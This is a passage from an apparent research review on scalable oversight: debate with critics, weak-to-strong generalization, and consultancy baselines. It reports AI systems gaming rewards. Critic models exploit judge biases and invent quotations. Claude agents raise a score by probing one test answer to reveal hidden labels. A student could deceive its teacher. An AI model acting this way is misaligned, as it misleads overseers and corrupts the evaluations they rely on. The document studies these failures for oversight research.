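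In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit this judge. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy further, almost to the level of ordinary debate with the normal judge. Rebuttals made no difference with the normal judge, so they may be useful mainly when the judge is weak. However, both sides in this test also used the extra turns to write in capital letters and make accusations.

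### Critics who learn to fool the judge

All the successful runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early trials without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long responses. The solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. A word limit would be a poor permanent solution, because it also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

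The critic did not stay honest even with the limit. The usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them. It often conceded that solutions were correct early in training but rarely did by the end. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and, with the weakened judge, invented quotations.

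Wells and colleagues (2026) got worse results with critics in a similar experiment at about the same time. They trained Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, on competition mathematics with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Their critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh and emotive language. In a version with two critic turns, it learned to agree with the solution first and then condemn it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

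Surprisingly, the solutions kept getting more accurate, and with the weak judge they ended up more accurate than those of a solver trained without a critic. This can happen because training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, correct solutions still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, so training favours them. Wells and colleagues used a single random seed and described their results as preliminary.

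Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the task. They say the Qwen model could already solve and judge nearly all the problems in that dataset, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, so both the solver and the critic still had something to learn. A critic with few real errors to find would have more incentive to invent some.

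The task probably doesn't explain everything, though. Wells and colleagues blamed the rules, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and gave it the last word. Kenton's main experiment had both features, and its critic also dominated when there was no word limit. In the Qwen experiment, critiques could be up to 768 tokens long, or very roughly 500 to 600 words, several times Kenton's highest limit. Repeating the Qwen experiment with 150-word critiques would help separate the effect of the task from that of the word limit.

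Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by having models write many solutions and critiques, then selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, and selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference. But in Kenton's preliminary trials, an untrained critic did no better than the baseline. Arcadia's main experiments covered only 28 questions, and selecting among finished answers cannot teach a solver a trick that works on every problem. An untrained critic may therefore be good enough only until the solver learns such tricks.

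More elaborate rules do not necessarily solve the problem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models with the prover-estimator protocol, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to handle obfuscated arguments. They found that the incentives still went wrong, even when they matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

A dishonest critic matters less if the developer will use only the solver's first answer after training, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton envisage. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who may argue a bad case as long as this improves that answer. By this standard, even the Qwen experiment was partly a success. Irving and colleagues had hoped for more, since they wanted honesty to be the winning strategy for both debaters.

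An honest critic may also struggle to convince current judges. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained critics using the true answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. The researchers do not know why, but suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

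## Weak-to-strong generalization

In weak-to-strong training, a large model trains on a small model's labels. There is no critic, as there is in debate training, to point out errors that the judge might otherwise reward, so the large model may learn the task or may only learn to copy the small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI presented the method in December 2023 as a new research direction. GPT-4, the largest model they used, is far behind current systems, but most later work on the subject starts from their experiments.

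### The 2023 experiments

The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest, which was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. For a language task, they trained the small model (the teacher) on half of the labelled examples. The teacher then labelled the other half with probabilities, such as an 80% chance that a film review is positive, and the large model (the student) trained on those labels. They measured the results by the performance gap recovered (PGR).

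The 22 language tasks had yes-or-no answers and covered subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. In chess, the models had to find the best first move in a puzzle. In reward modelling, they had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, as reward models do when chatbots are trained on human feedback.

| Task | PGR with plain training on the teacher's labels | What helped most |
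|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | The confidence loss (up to nearly 0.8) |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 0.4 when teacher and student were close | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the conversations (0.1 to 0.2 higher) |

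Student models beat their teachers in almost every pairing, although they were trained only to match them. But the result was weakest on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers align models. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

With a given teacher, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it on chess. For chess, the researchers therefore tried increasing model size in small steps. The teacher trained a slightly larger model, which labelled new puzzles for a larger one, and so on up to the largest. This method helped on chess, but only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

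A student can outperform its teacher and still perform worse than it did before training. Some chess students with very weak teachers found fewer correct moves than the same model did without puzzle training. PGR does not show this decline because it compares the student with its teacher, not with the model before that training.

### Letting the student disagree

The most successful method on language tasks was the confidence loss. A loss is a number that measures how far a model's predictions are from a target, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. The formula is

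L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x)).

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer to question x is yes, and f_w(x) is the teacher's. The term f̂(x) is the student's own answer, set to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a prediction fits a target. The weight α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

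This is equivalent to training the student towards a weighted average of the two answers, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x). Suppose the teacher gives yes a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.3, which is below the threshold and so counts as 0. At the start, α is 0 and the target is 0.8, so training pushes the student towards yes. Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, and training pushes the student towards no. The student first learns from the teacher what kind of answer the task requires, and its own answers are given more weight later.

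This method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest teacher and the largest student. GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher performed close to GPT-3.5's level. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain training.

The confidence loss also depends on knowing what share of the correct answers are yes, which a real supervisor might not know. The researchers had balanced their datasets so that this share was about half, and they set the threshold so that exactly half of the student's answers in each batch counted as yes. They considered this practical only for tasks with a few possible answers, so it does not transfer easily to writing an essay or a program. The loss also rewards any confident answer, even a wrong one, so it works only if the student tends to be right when it disagrees with its teacher.

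### Why a student can beat its teacher

The first explanation is that the student may have already learned to do the task in pretraining, so even faulty labels may be enough to show it which of its abilities to use.

Burns and colleagues found some direct evidence for this by using true labels to train a simple classifier to read the right answer from the student model's internal activity. The classifier was right 72% of the time on the original student and 78% of the time after the student had trained on the teacher's labels. Training the whole student on true labels gave 82% accuracy. The teacher's faulty labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to find inside the student, even where the student did not give those answers itself.

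The student does not need to have seen the task in pretraining. In one experiment, the students were image models pretrained on unlabeled pictures. Their teacher, an older model called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. The stronger student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.42.

The second explanation is that how much a student can improve on its teacher depends on whether the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose two teachers each label 100 reviews as positive or negative and get 30 wrong. The first teacher's mistakes are random, so nothing in a review indicates whether its label is wrong. The student can match the labels best by learning what makes a review positive, so it may end up more accurate than the teacher. The second teacher's mistakes are all on sarcastic reviews. Its student can match every label by misreading sarcasm in the same way, which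 leaves it little room to improve.

Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial labels. Students trained on true labels with random flips became much more accurate than those labels, but they improved very little when the teacher was designed so that they could reproduce it exactly. In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every question stating the teacher's answer. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

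Ordinary small models make mistakes that are fairly hard to copy, and larger students copied fewer of them than smaller students did. But students could still learn these mistakes with enough training. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training at the peak would have raised PGR by about 0.15 on language tasks and 0.05 on reward modelling. The researchers could find the peak only by checking the true labels, which a real supervisor would not have.

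### What the later theory adds

Mathematical work since 2023 supports much of this account. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 10 on a suitable scale and the disagreement is 4, the student's error is at most 6. A student that copies its teacher perfectly never disagrees with it, so it gains nothing. The assumptions matter because, in general, a student can also disagree with its teacher by being wrong.

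*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses a small neural network that learns from a simpler one. With plenty of data, the student outperforms its teacher early in training and then gets worse as training continues, much as the language models did.

There is less agreement about pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it essential. In the paper's model, the true answer to a task corresponds to a direction in a high-dimensional space, and the student has to turn towards it. A student that starts in a random direction is almost at right angles to the true direction, and on hard tasks it stays there even when it trains on true labels. Pretraining finds the direction in which the unlabelled data vary most. If this is close enough to the true direction, later training on faulty labels keeps the student in the right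 region.

Leaving out a term that vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, the student's expected squared distance from the truth after T steps is at most

a · D₀ + (1 − a) · (7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²).

D₀ is the starting limit on its distance, and a is a weight that begins at 1 and shrinks with each step. Training therefore moves the limit from D₀ towards the expression in brackets. Its first part comes from random variation between examples. In the second part, φ measures how far the teacher's labels bias the training, and μ measures how strongly training pulls towards the truth. Doubling the bias makes this second part four times as large, and further training does not remove it.

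The theorem bounds the student's error, but not relative to the teacher's, so it does not establish when the student outperforms the teacher. In the simulations, students that started close to the truth overtook their teacher, but after very long training they drifted back towards its level.

Yao and colleagues also trained students from 471 copies of two open language models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, saved at different stages of pretraining. The students predicted which answers people would find more helpful or less harmful. Students from the earliest copies failed to beat their teachers, but later ones succeeded, and then their accuracy levelled off. This fits the theory, but the teacher stayed the same throughout, so the earliest students may have failed simply because they were still weaker than their teachers.

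Medvedev and colleagues (2025), whose work Hase summarises, showed that a student can outperform its teacher without any pretraining. They studied simple networks in which the student is wider than the teacher. The student tends to learn real patterns before it learns the teacher's errors, so it does better as long as training stops early. Yao and colleagues accept that such cases exist and limit their claim to language models. A high PGR therefore does not prove that the student already had the knowledge and only needed prompting to use it.

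Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, give a reason to expect that part of the gap will remain. They assume that the strong model already contains the desired behaviour along with several others, and that the weak model's answers are imperfect evidence of which one to use. Training directly on those answers also teaches the strong model their faults. In label refinement, the strong model reads some of the weak model's answers, writes its own and trains on those. This avoids many of the faults, but the strong model remains partly unsure which behaviour to adopt, so some of its new answers follow the wrong one. Collecting more answers does not change that proportion.

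The researchers prove that both methods leave some error even with unlimited data. They also describe an ideal procedure that avoids this error by separating the strong model's behaviours, finding the one that the weak answers most resemble, and training on only that one. In a small test, they tried to teach GPT-4o mini a persona. Plain training made its answers less accurate and refinement only partly taught the persona, but a simple version of the ideal procedure avoided both problems. They doubt that the procedure is practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, where behaviours are harder to separate.

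### Mixed results on other models

Burns and colleagues used OpenAI's private models, but researchers have since tried their methods on other models. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports tests on two pairs of open models, each with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and a student of 7 or 8 billion. Each score below is the average of several measures of how often a model's answers win head-to-head comparisons.

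| | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 22.8 | 21.8 |
| Student before training | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Student after plain training on the original teacher's answers | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Student after training with the confidence loss | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| Student after plain training on a preference-tuned teacher's answers | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Student after contrastive training | 52.7 | 41.6 |

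The Qwen student finished slightly above its original teacher, so it had generalized from weak to strong by the 2023 standard, but it had lost about a third of its own earlier score. The Llama student finished below both its teacher and its starting point. Training with the confidence loss recovered only a small part of the drop caused by plain training.

This was a harder test than the original. The students had to write free-form answers instead of choosing yes or no, and they had already been through a developer's post-training, so further training could undo more of what they had learned. The comparison also comes from researchers with a rival method, who had less reason to tune the older ones carefully. Even so, it shows that the confidence loss does not work in every setting.

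Their own method uses two versions of the small teacher, one from before preference training and one from after. It generates answers by favouring words that are much more likely under the later version than the earlier one, which brings out what the preference training taught. The student then learns from these answers. The student gained less from much smaller teachers than from teachers close to its own size, as in chess. In the 2023 language tasks, by contrast, the confidence loss helped most when the gap between teacher and student was widest.

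Weak supervision can also fail when the teacher does the task badly. Somerstep and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models' answers to school mathematics problems. One alternative is to train on correct labels for easy questions instead of unreliable labels for hard ones. Hase and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2, on questions ranging from primary-school science to university level. Training on easy questions usually gave 70% to 100% of the benefit of training on hard ones. Burns and colleagues had less success with chess, where training on easy puzzles improved the average score but did not help with the hardest puzzles.

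A student might also mislead its teacher, a danger that Somerstep and colleagues cite from *Super(ficial)-alignment*, a 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues. The student could behave well on everything its teacher can check and badly elsewhere. PGR would detect this only if the test included questions the teacher could not check, along with their true labels.

### Nine Claude agents and one score

In April 2026, Anthropic announced an attempt to automate this research. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23.

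Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as changing how much each training example counts. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. They did not have the true labels, but they could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. Without separate starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, but they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had.

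The agents spent about seven times as many hours on the problem as the two researchers, assuming the researchers worked eight-hour days. The agents could also invent new methods, while the researchers had tuned existing ones. Even with these advantages, a gain from 0.23 to 0.97 is very large, and it shows that a weak teacher's labels can be enough to get close to the ceiling, at least on this task.

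*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes several of the methods. One, with a PGR of 0.93, was based on the principle that a model's preference between two answers should stay the same when their order is reversed. The agent adjusted the student to make its preferences confident and independent of order, which requires no labels. Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, prompted the untrained student for its preference using several wordings of the question. It used the replies to estimate when the teacher's label was likely to be wrong, corrected the labels, trained the student and repeated the process. Like the confidence loss, both methods rely heavily on the student's existing knowledge.

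The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so the student could ignore its teacher.
- In coding, they ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also grouped programs by the model that had written them, because some models were right more often.
- They trained many versions of a model with different random starting values, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation.
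- They changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the PGR went up, which revealed the true label.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries. But agents could submit predictions an unlimited number of times, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become part of the development process. The 0.97 may therefore be somewhat too high, even without deliberate cheating.

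Results on new tasks gave a better indication of what the agents had found. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, changing the settings but not the design. The best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline. The second achieved 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. It relied on the student's unaided guesses, which were much less accurate on coding.

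The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which answers people found helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within random variation. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, the method tested was the label-correcting one, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method that reached a PGR of 0.97 may never have been tested at this scale.

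### A solved puzzle that did not carry over

Weak-to-strong training was closer to a puzzle in Kuhn's sense than most alignment problems are. Everyone involved accepted PGR as the measure of success, so the agents could find out within hours whether an idea had worked. Nobody had known whether the ceiling could be reached, and the agents came close to showing that it could on one pair of models and one dataset.

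The agents' tricks show that the score did not fully define the task. The researchers wanted to know how much a student could learn from a weak teacher, so they had to reject entries that raised PGR in other ways. They could do this because they still understood the agents' methods, but they expect those methods to become harder to understand.

The trial on Sonnet 4 shows why a high score did not produce an exemplar. The label-correcting method depended on the student having clear preferences when forced to choose between two answers. On the production data, Sonnet's base model had only weak preferences, so the method had little to correct the labels with. Wen and colleagues worked this out after the method had failed, whereas Bernoulli could use Huygens's pendulum to solve the water tank because he already knew what the two problems had in common.

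The researchers suspect that they measured the model's preferences badly because they asked for an immediate choice and did not let the model reason first. A single trial of one method is too little to show that the agents' ideas cannot work on larger models. A more informative test would be to predict from several production models' unaided preferences which of them the best method would help, then try it on all of them. Anthropic has since had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy. That work also has agents improve a score, on problems where people can agree on the score more easily than on what it measures.

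## How large the gains are, and against which baseline

None of these demonstrations has become a shared template, perhaps because the gains are too small or because researchers dispute the set-ups that produced them. It makes sense to test the two explanations together, since the size of a gain depends on the baseline.

### One result, several sizes

In Google DeepMind's debate training experiment, accuracy on mathematics problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with true answers as the reward. The critic therefore added about 2 percentage points, which is about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on true answers. The error rate fell from 27.4% to 25.3%, or about 8% fewer mistakes than without a critic.

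The debate solver's gain of about 2 points comes to as much as 45% of the gap because training on true answers added only 4.7 points. If true answers had raised accuracy to 90%, the same gain would have recovered 12%. The narrow gap also makes the percentage unstable, since one point more or less for the debate solver would change it by about 21 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues call the absolute effect small and put more weight on the finding that accuracy held up as training continued, a benefit that comparing peak accuracies leaves out.

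The choice of baseline can also turn a gain into a loss. If a model answers 75% of questions correctly, a judge who believes whatever it tells her scores 50% under assigned consultancy and 75% under open consultancy. A score of 70% after debate is then 20 points above the first baseline and 5 points below the second. Both comparisons are correct, so running more debates would not settle whether debate produced a gain or a loss.

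In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, debate similarly beat the judge working alone by about 30 points but lost by about 8 points to arguments from two separate advisers.

### The case for letting the adviser choose

Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* that researchers should use open consultancy as their baseline instead of assigned consultancy. His version includes a training stage that later experiments have mostly left out. In this stage, an adviser picks an answer and justifies it, and a judge who knows less estimates the probability that it is right. That probability is the adviser's reward. After training, the developer uses whichever answer the adviser picks.

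Roger had in mind an adviser that might deliberately mislead the judge. Letting such an adviser choose which answer to argue for is less risky than it may seem, because training rewards it only for being convincing. If the best argument for the right answer is more convincing than the best argument for the wrong one, the adviser gets more reward by telling the truth, whatever it would prefer to do. The method can fail on questions where the best argument for the wrong answer is at least as convincing. Roger says a developer who knew which questions those were would do better to toss a coin than to consult an AI.

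Roger also thinks open consultancy can beat debate. In his model, true arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but judges are erratic. A debate judge compares one argument for each side, so the true side often loses by chance. If the average difference is a fifth of the standard deviation of each argument's convincingness, the true side wins only about 56% of debates. In open consultancy, an adviser that cannot predict the judge's erratic reactions, but has learned from many questions that true arguments do slightly better, will choose the true side every time. Roger admits that the model is somewhat unrealistic, partly because it assumes that an argument is just as convincing next to its rival as it is alone.

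Open consultancy is also the better baseline in practice because it is close to what debate would have to replace. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, people who use AI typically review a single model's answer. Elasky and colleagues chose open consultancy for their experiments partly because consultancy looks artificially weak when the adviser has to defend an answer it would not otherwise give.

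### The case for assigning the answer

One of the researchers behind the earlier debate experiments replied to Roger that they had never meant anyone to use an adviser that is wrong half the time. They wanted to measure how much useful information a judge gets from each form of supervision. If an adviser is usually right, a judge can score well just by deferring to it, which leaves little room for a better method to show an advantage. The researcher thought the fair comparison for open consultancy was open debate, in which the model also picks the answer it defends.

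Akbir Khan, first author on the study in which copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated, disputed the premise that true arguments are more convincing. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert who saw only one might accept it. In a debate, she would see both and have to choose. On questions where the lie is more convincing, a deceptive adviser can mislead her every time under open consultancy, whereas assigned consultancy makes it argue for the truth half the time.

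Khan and Roger disagreed less than this suggests. Khan thought open consultancy was the better baseline for AI control, a neighbouring field that tries to get useful work from AI systems that may be working against their users. Roger accepted that debate would probably work better with very capable AIs, and that assigned consultancy makes sense as a "debugging baseline" for researchers trying to get debate to work.

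The debate training experiment provides some evidence on their disagreement. Roger noted that ordinary training on human feedback is almost the same as open consultancy, since the model picks its own answer and is rewarded according to the reward model's score. The solver that Kenton's team trained without a critic fits this description well. Its answers first became more accurate, as Roger would expect, then less accurate as it learned tricks that fooled the judge, which fits Khan's objection. Debate beat this demanding baseline by only 2 points at the peak. The judge was an AI, and the same tricks might not have fooled a person.

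### How often the adviser has to be right

If a study of assigned consultancy reports separate results for true and false advice, we can also use it to estimate roughly how open consultancy would have done. Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 claims reports these separately. Its figures imply that judges finished with the right answer in about 84% of the 218 sessions in which the consultant argued for the truth, and in about 37% of the 230 in which it argued for a falsehood. If an adviser is right on a share q of the questions, the judge's expected accuracy is therefore 0.84q + 0.37(1 − q), compared with 70% for debate.

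| How often the adviser is right | Judge's expected accuracy with the adviser | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 9 points |
| 70% | 70% | None |
| 90% | 79% | −9 points |

By the same calculation, debate's lead in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* would also disappear if the adviser were right about 86% of the time.

The calculation assumes that judges would respond to an answer the model chose itself as they did to one it was assigned. They might trust the model more if they knew it was usually right, which would raise their score. But the model's own mistakes may be harder to spot than falsehoods it was told to defend, which would lower their score.

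A higher average can also come from questions the AI already gets right, which least need oversight. If an adviser is right about 90 of 100 questions, judges would get roughly 76 of those 90 right with the adviser and 63 with debate. On the 10 questions where the adviser is wrong, they would get about 4 right with the adviser and 7 with debate, assuming those questions are as easy to debate as the rest. A developer who wants the most correct labels would therefore choose the adviser, while one who mainly wants to catch the AI's mistakes would choose debate.

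### Scoring the reward for honesty

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, think both baselines are misleading. They say that beating assigned consultancy shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time, and that scores under open consultancy depend on how truthful current models happen to be. They imagine a protocol, OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes the AI. With today's fairly truthful models and a weak judge, OpenTrust would score higher than any real oversight method, even though it involves no oversight.

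They propose to score the adviser instead of the judge. The researcher runs the protocol twice on each question, with the adviser arguing for the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in the other. The agent score difference is

ASD = log p₁ − log p₀,

where p₁ is the probability that the judge gives to the right answer when the adviser argues for it, and p₀ is the probability that she gives to the wrong answer when the adviser argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29, so the adviser does better by telling the truth. A judge who believes everything gives a probability of 1 in both runs. Her score is therefore 0, however accurate the model would be if left to itself.

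Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as advisers, some of which had a calculator. They used a version of the score based on squared errors, which has a maximum of 2:

| Protocol | Score |
|---|---|
| Debate (four formats) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, with questions (four formats) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

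On this scale, debate scores far higher than consultancy but only slightly higher than the judge alone. In probability terms, the judge's average confidence in the right answer rose from about 81% alone to 84–86% after debate. Consultancy's very low scores suggest that this judge became more gullible when it could question the consultant. However, the consultants also had a different prompt, which told them that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct.

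The score requires no assumption about how often an adviser lies, but as Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge, it works only if current models can imitate a dishonest adviser reasonably well when asked to. It measures how strongly a protocol would push a model towards honesty, so a developer who needs accurate labels this year would still want a separate measure of how many answers a judge would get right.

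### Human judges against the harder baseline

In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model. The later human studies of debate do not seem to have changed this. Both Rahman's team and Carro and colleagues, whose October 2026 study is the newest, compared debate with an adviser who had to defend an assigned answer. (With AI judges, Elasky's team did find that debate beat open consultancy, in three pairings of models out of five.)

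Jain's fact-checking study comes closest to an exception. People who saw the AI's evidence but not its verdict helped raise accuracy above the AI's own. But they judged only the sentences the AI was least sure about, and people who saw none of the AI's work would have produced nearly half of the gain.

In Carro's data, human judges were right 57.6% of the time after a debate, while the weaker AI models that also served as judges averaged about 80% on the same questions before seeing one. On average, then, a person who simply deferred to one of these models would have beaten the debate group by more than 20 percentage points. The comparison is harsh, since the researchers deliberately recruited many people with false beliefs about the topics, and the models may have seen the facts in training. Still, it is hard to present 57.6% as a practical success when asking a weaker model works so much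 better.

### What gains are usual

Research on people working with AI in other fields gives some idea of what to expect. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

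The contrast was sharper when the AI was better than the people. The combination beat people alone by 0.74 but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The advice raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but always following it would have added another 4. In the same researchers' experiment with bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

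Debate's gains are not unusually small by these standards. Using a common conversion from percentages, the rise from 60% to 70% in Rahman's study is about 0.25 standard deviations, and the rise from 78% to 88% in Khan's is about 0.4. But the baseline in both studies was an adviser that was wrong about half the time, and the review suggests that a method that beats a weak baseline may well lose to a strong one.

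The average loss against the stronger baseline may be avoidable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people learned the right answers as they went along. People who received both this feedback and explanations from the AI tended to do better than the better of human or AI alone (by 0.30), while those who received explanations without feedback did worse (by 0.31). The evidence is tentative, because no experiment varied the feedback itself and the papers differed in other ways.

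If feedback does help, practice on questions with known answers could make people better supervisors. But it would also mean that some experiments make their methods look more effective than they are, including Bowman's, where participants saw the correct answer after every question.

### Whether small gains explain the lack of an exemplar

The premises of the argument from small effects are that the demonstrations have produced only small gains and that researchers adopt a result as an exemplar only if its gain is large. If both are true, it is no surprise that no demonstration has become an exemplar.

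The first premise, that the gains are small, holds for some comparisons but not others. Bowman's human-model pairs beat people working alone by 18 and 28 points. In weak-to-strong training, Anthropic's agents raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) from 0.23 to 0.97, a large gain. The field has not adopted that work as a template either, so small gains cannot fully explain the lack of consolidation.

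The second premise conflicts with Kuhn's view that an achievement that founds a tradition, such as Franklin's theory of electricity, is at first mostly a promise of success. By that standard, a method that gained 2 points on a problem people cared about could still become an exemplar if others saw how to extend it.

Small gains take large samples to detect. A researcher needs about 360 independent judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of telling 70% accuracy from 60%, and about 1,250 to tell 75% from 70%. The first human study in which debate succeeded had 154 debates and 96 consultancies. Carro's team calculated that they needed at least 200 people across ten groups, assuming a medium-sized effect, and recruited 507. A stricter baseline is likely to leave a smaller difference to detect, so most human studies are too small to make the comparison that would persuade sceptics.

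### Whether researchers agree on what counts as a win

One of the four tests for an exemplar is whether the community agrees on what counts as a solution. Debate does badly on this test because researchers compare it with different baselines. In 2026 alone, Carro's team used assigned consultancy as the baseline, Elasky's team used open consultancy, Jiang's team used both a judge alone and two separate advisers, and Kenton's team used a solver trained without a critic.

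The disagreement looks fairly easy to resolve, though. Roger and his critics mostly agreed about what each baseline measures, but differed over which question matters more. If researchers reported judges' results separately for true and false advice, as Rahman's team did, readers could work out the result for any adviser they had in mind. A research community can also tolerate some unsettled questions, as the electricians did with the number of electric fluids.

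Weak-to-strong training is the best evidence that an agreed measure would not be enough to consolidate the field. Its researchers had performance gap recovered (PGR) as a measure from the start, yet a method that scored well on it made no clear difference when applied to Claude Sonnet 4. Disputed baselines help to explain why debate results persuade some researchers and not others, but agreeing on a baseline would probably not give the field its exemplar.

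## Whether the experiments resemble the supervision of superhuman AI

Researchers could agree on how to score an oversight experiment and still doubt that the result applies to superhuman AI. Each of the three designs supports an argument by analogy that because a method worked for one supervisor and one stronger system, it should also work for people supervising superhuman AI, who will be in a similar position. The argument is strong only if the two situations are alike in the ways the method depends on. It probably doesn't matter that the stories in the debate studies are fiction, but it may matter a lot that the judges could have understood every sentence of them.

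| | Supervisor | Stronger system | Source of the gap | Answer key | Where the mapping breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real case | People, probably with AI help | AI that outperforms everyone at the task | Ability | None | |
| Sandwiching | Non-experts | A model that knows more than they do | Specialist knowledge | Experts or published answers | Nobody will rank above the model |
| Debate about a hidden text | A person or model without the text | Debaters who have read it | Information | Readers of the whole text | The judge can understand the evidence once she sees it |
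| Debate with nothing hidden | A weaker model | Stronger models | Ability | Published answers or automatic tests | Most debaters mislead only when told to |
| Weak-to-strong training | A small model | A large model | Ability | Existing labels | The teacher errs differently from people, and the student has already read human-level answers |

### Lacking information and lacking ability

In the hidden-text studies, the judge lacks information, and a debater can supply some of it by quoting the right passage. The judge in the ferry example understands the line about the half-full tank as well as the debaters do. A supervisor who lacks ability rather than information has a harder problem. Burns and colleagues imagine a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Its user can open every file and still not know whether the program is safe to run.

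The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues is the best evidence that the difference between a gap in information and a gap in ability matters. It included both, and debate clearly helped only when the article was hidden from the judge. A success with hidden texts is therefore weak evidence about gaps in ability, although the later gains that Elasky and colleagues found suggest that debate can sometimes help a less able judge too. Researchers can study gaps in ability directly by using weak models as judges, but then they have to ask how much a weak model resembles a person.

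### What a small teacher leaves out

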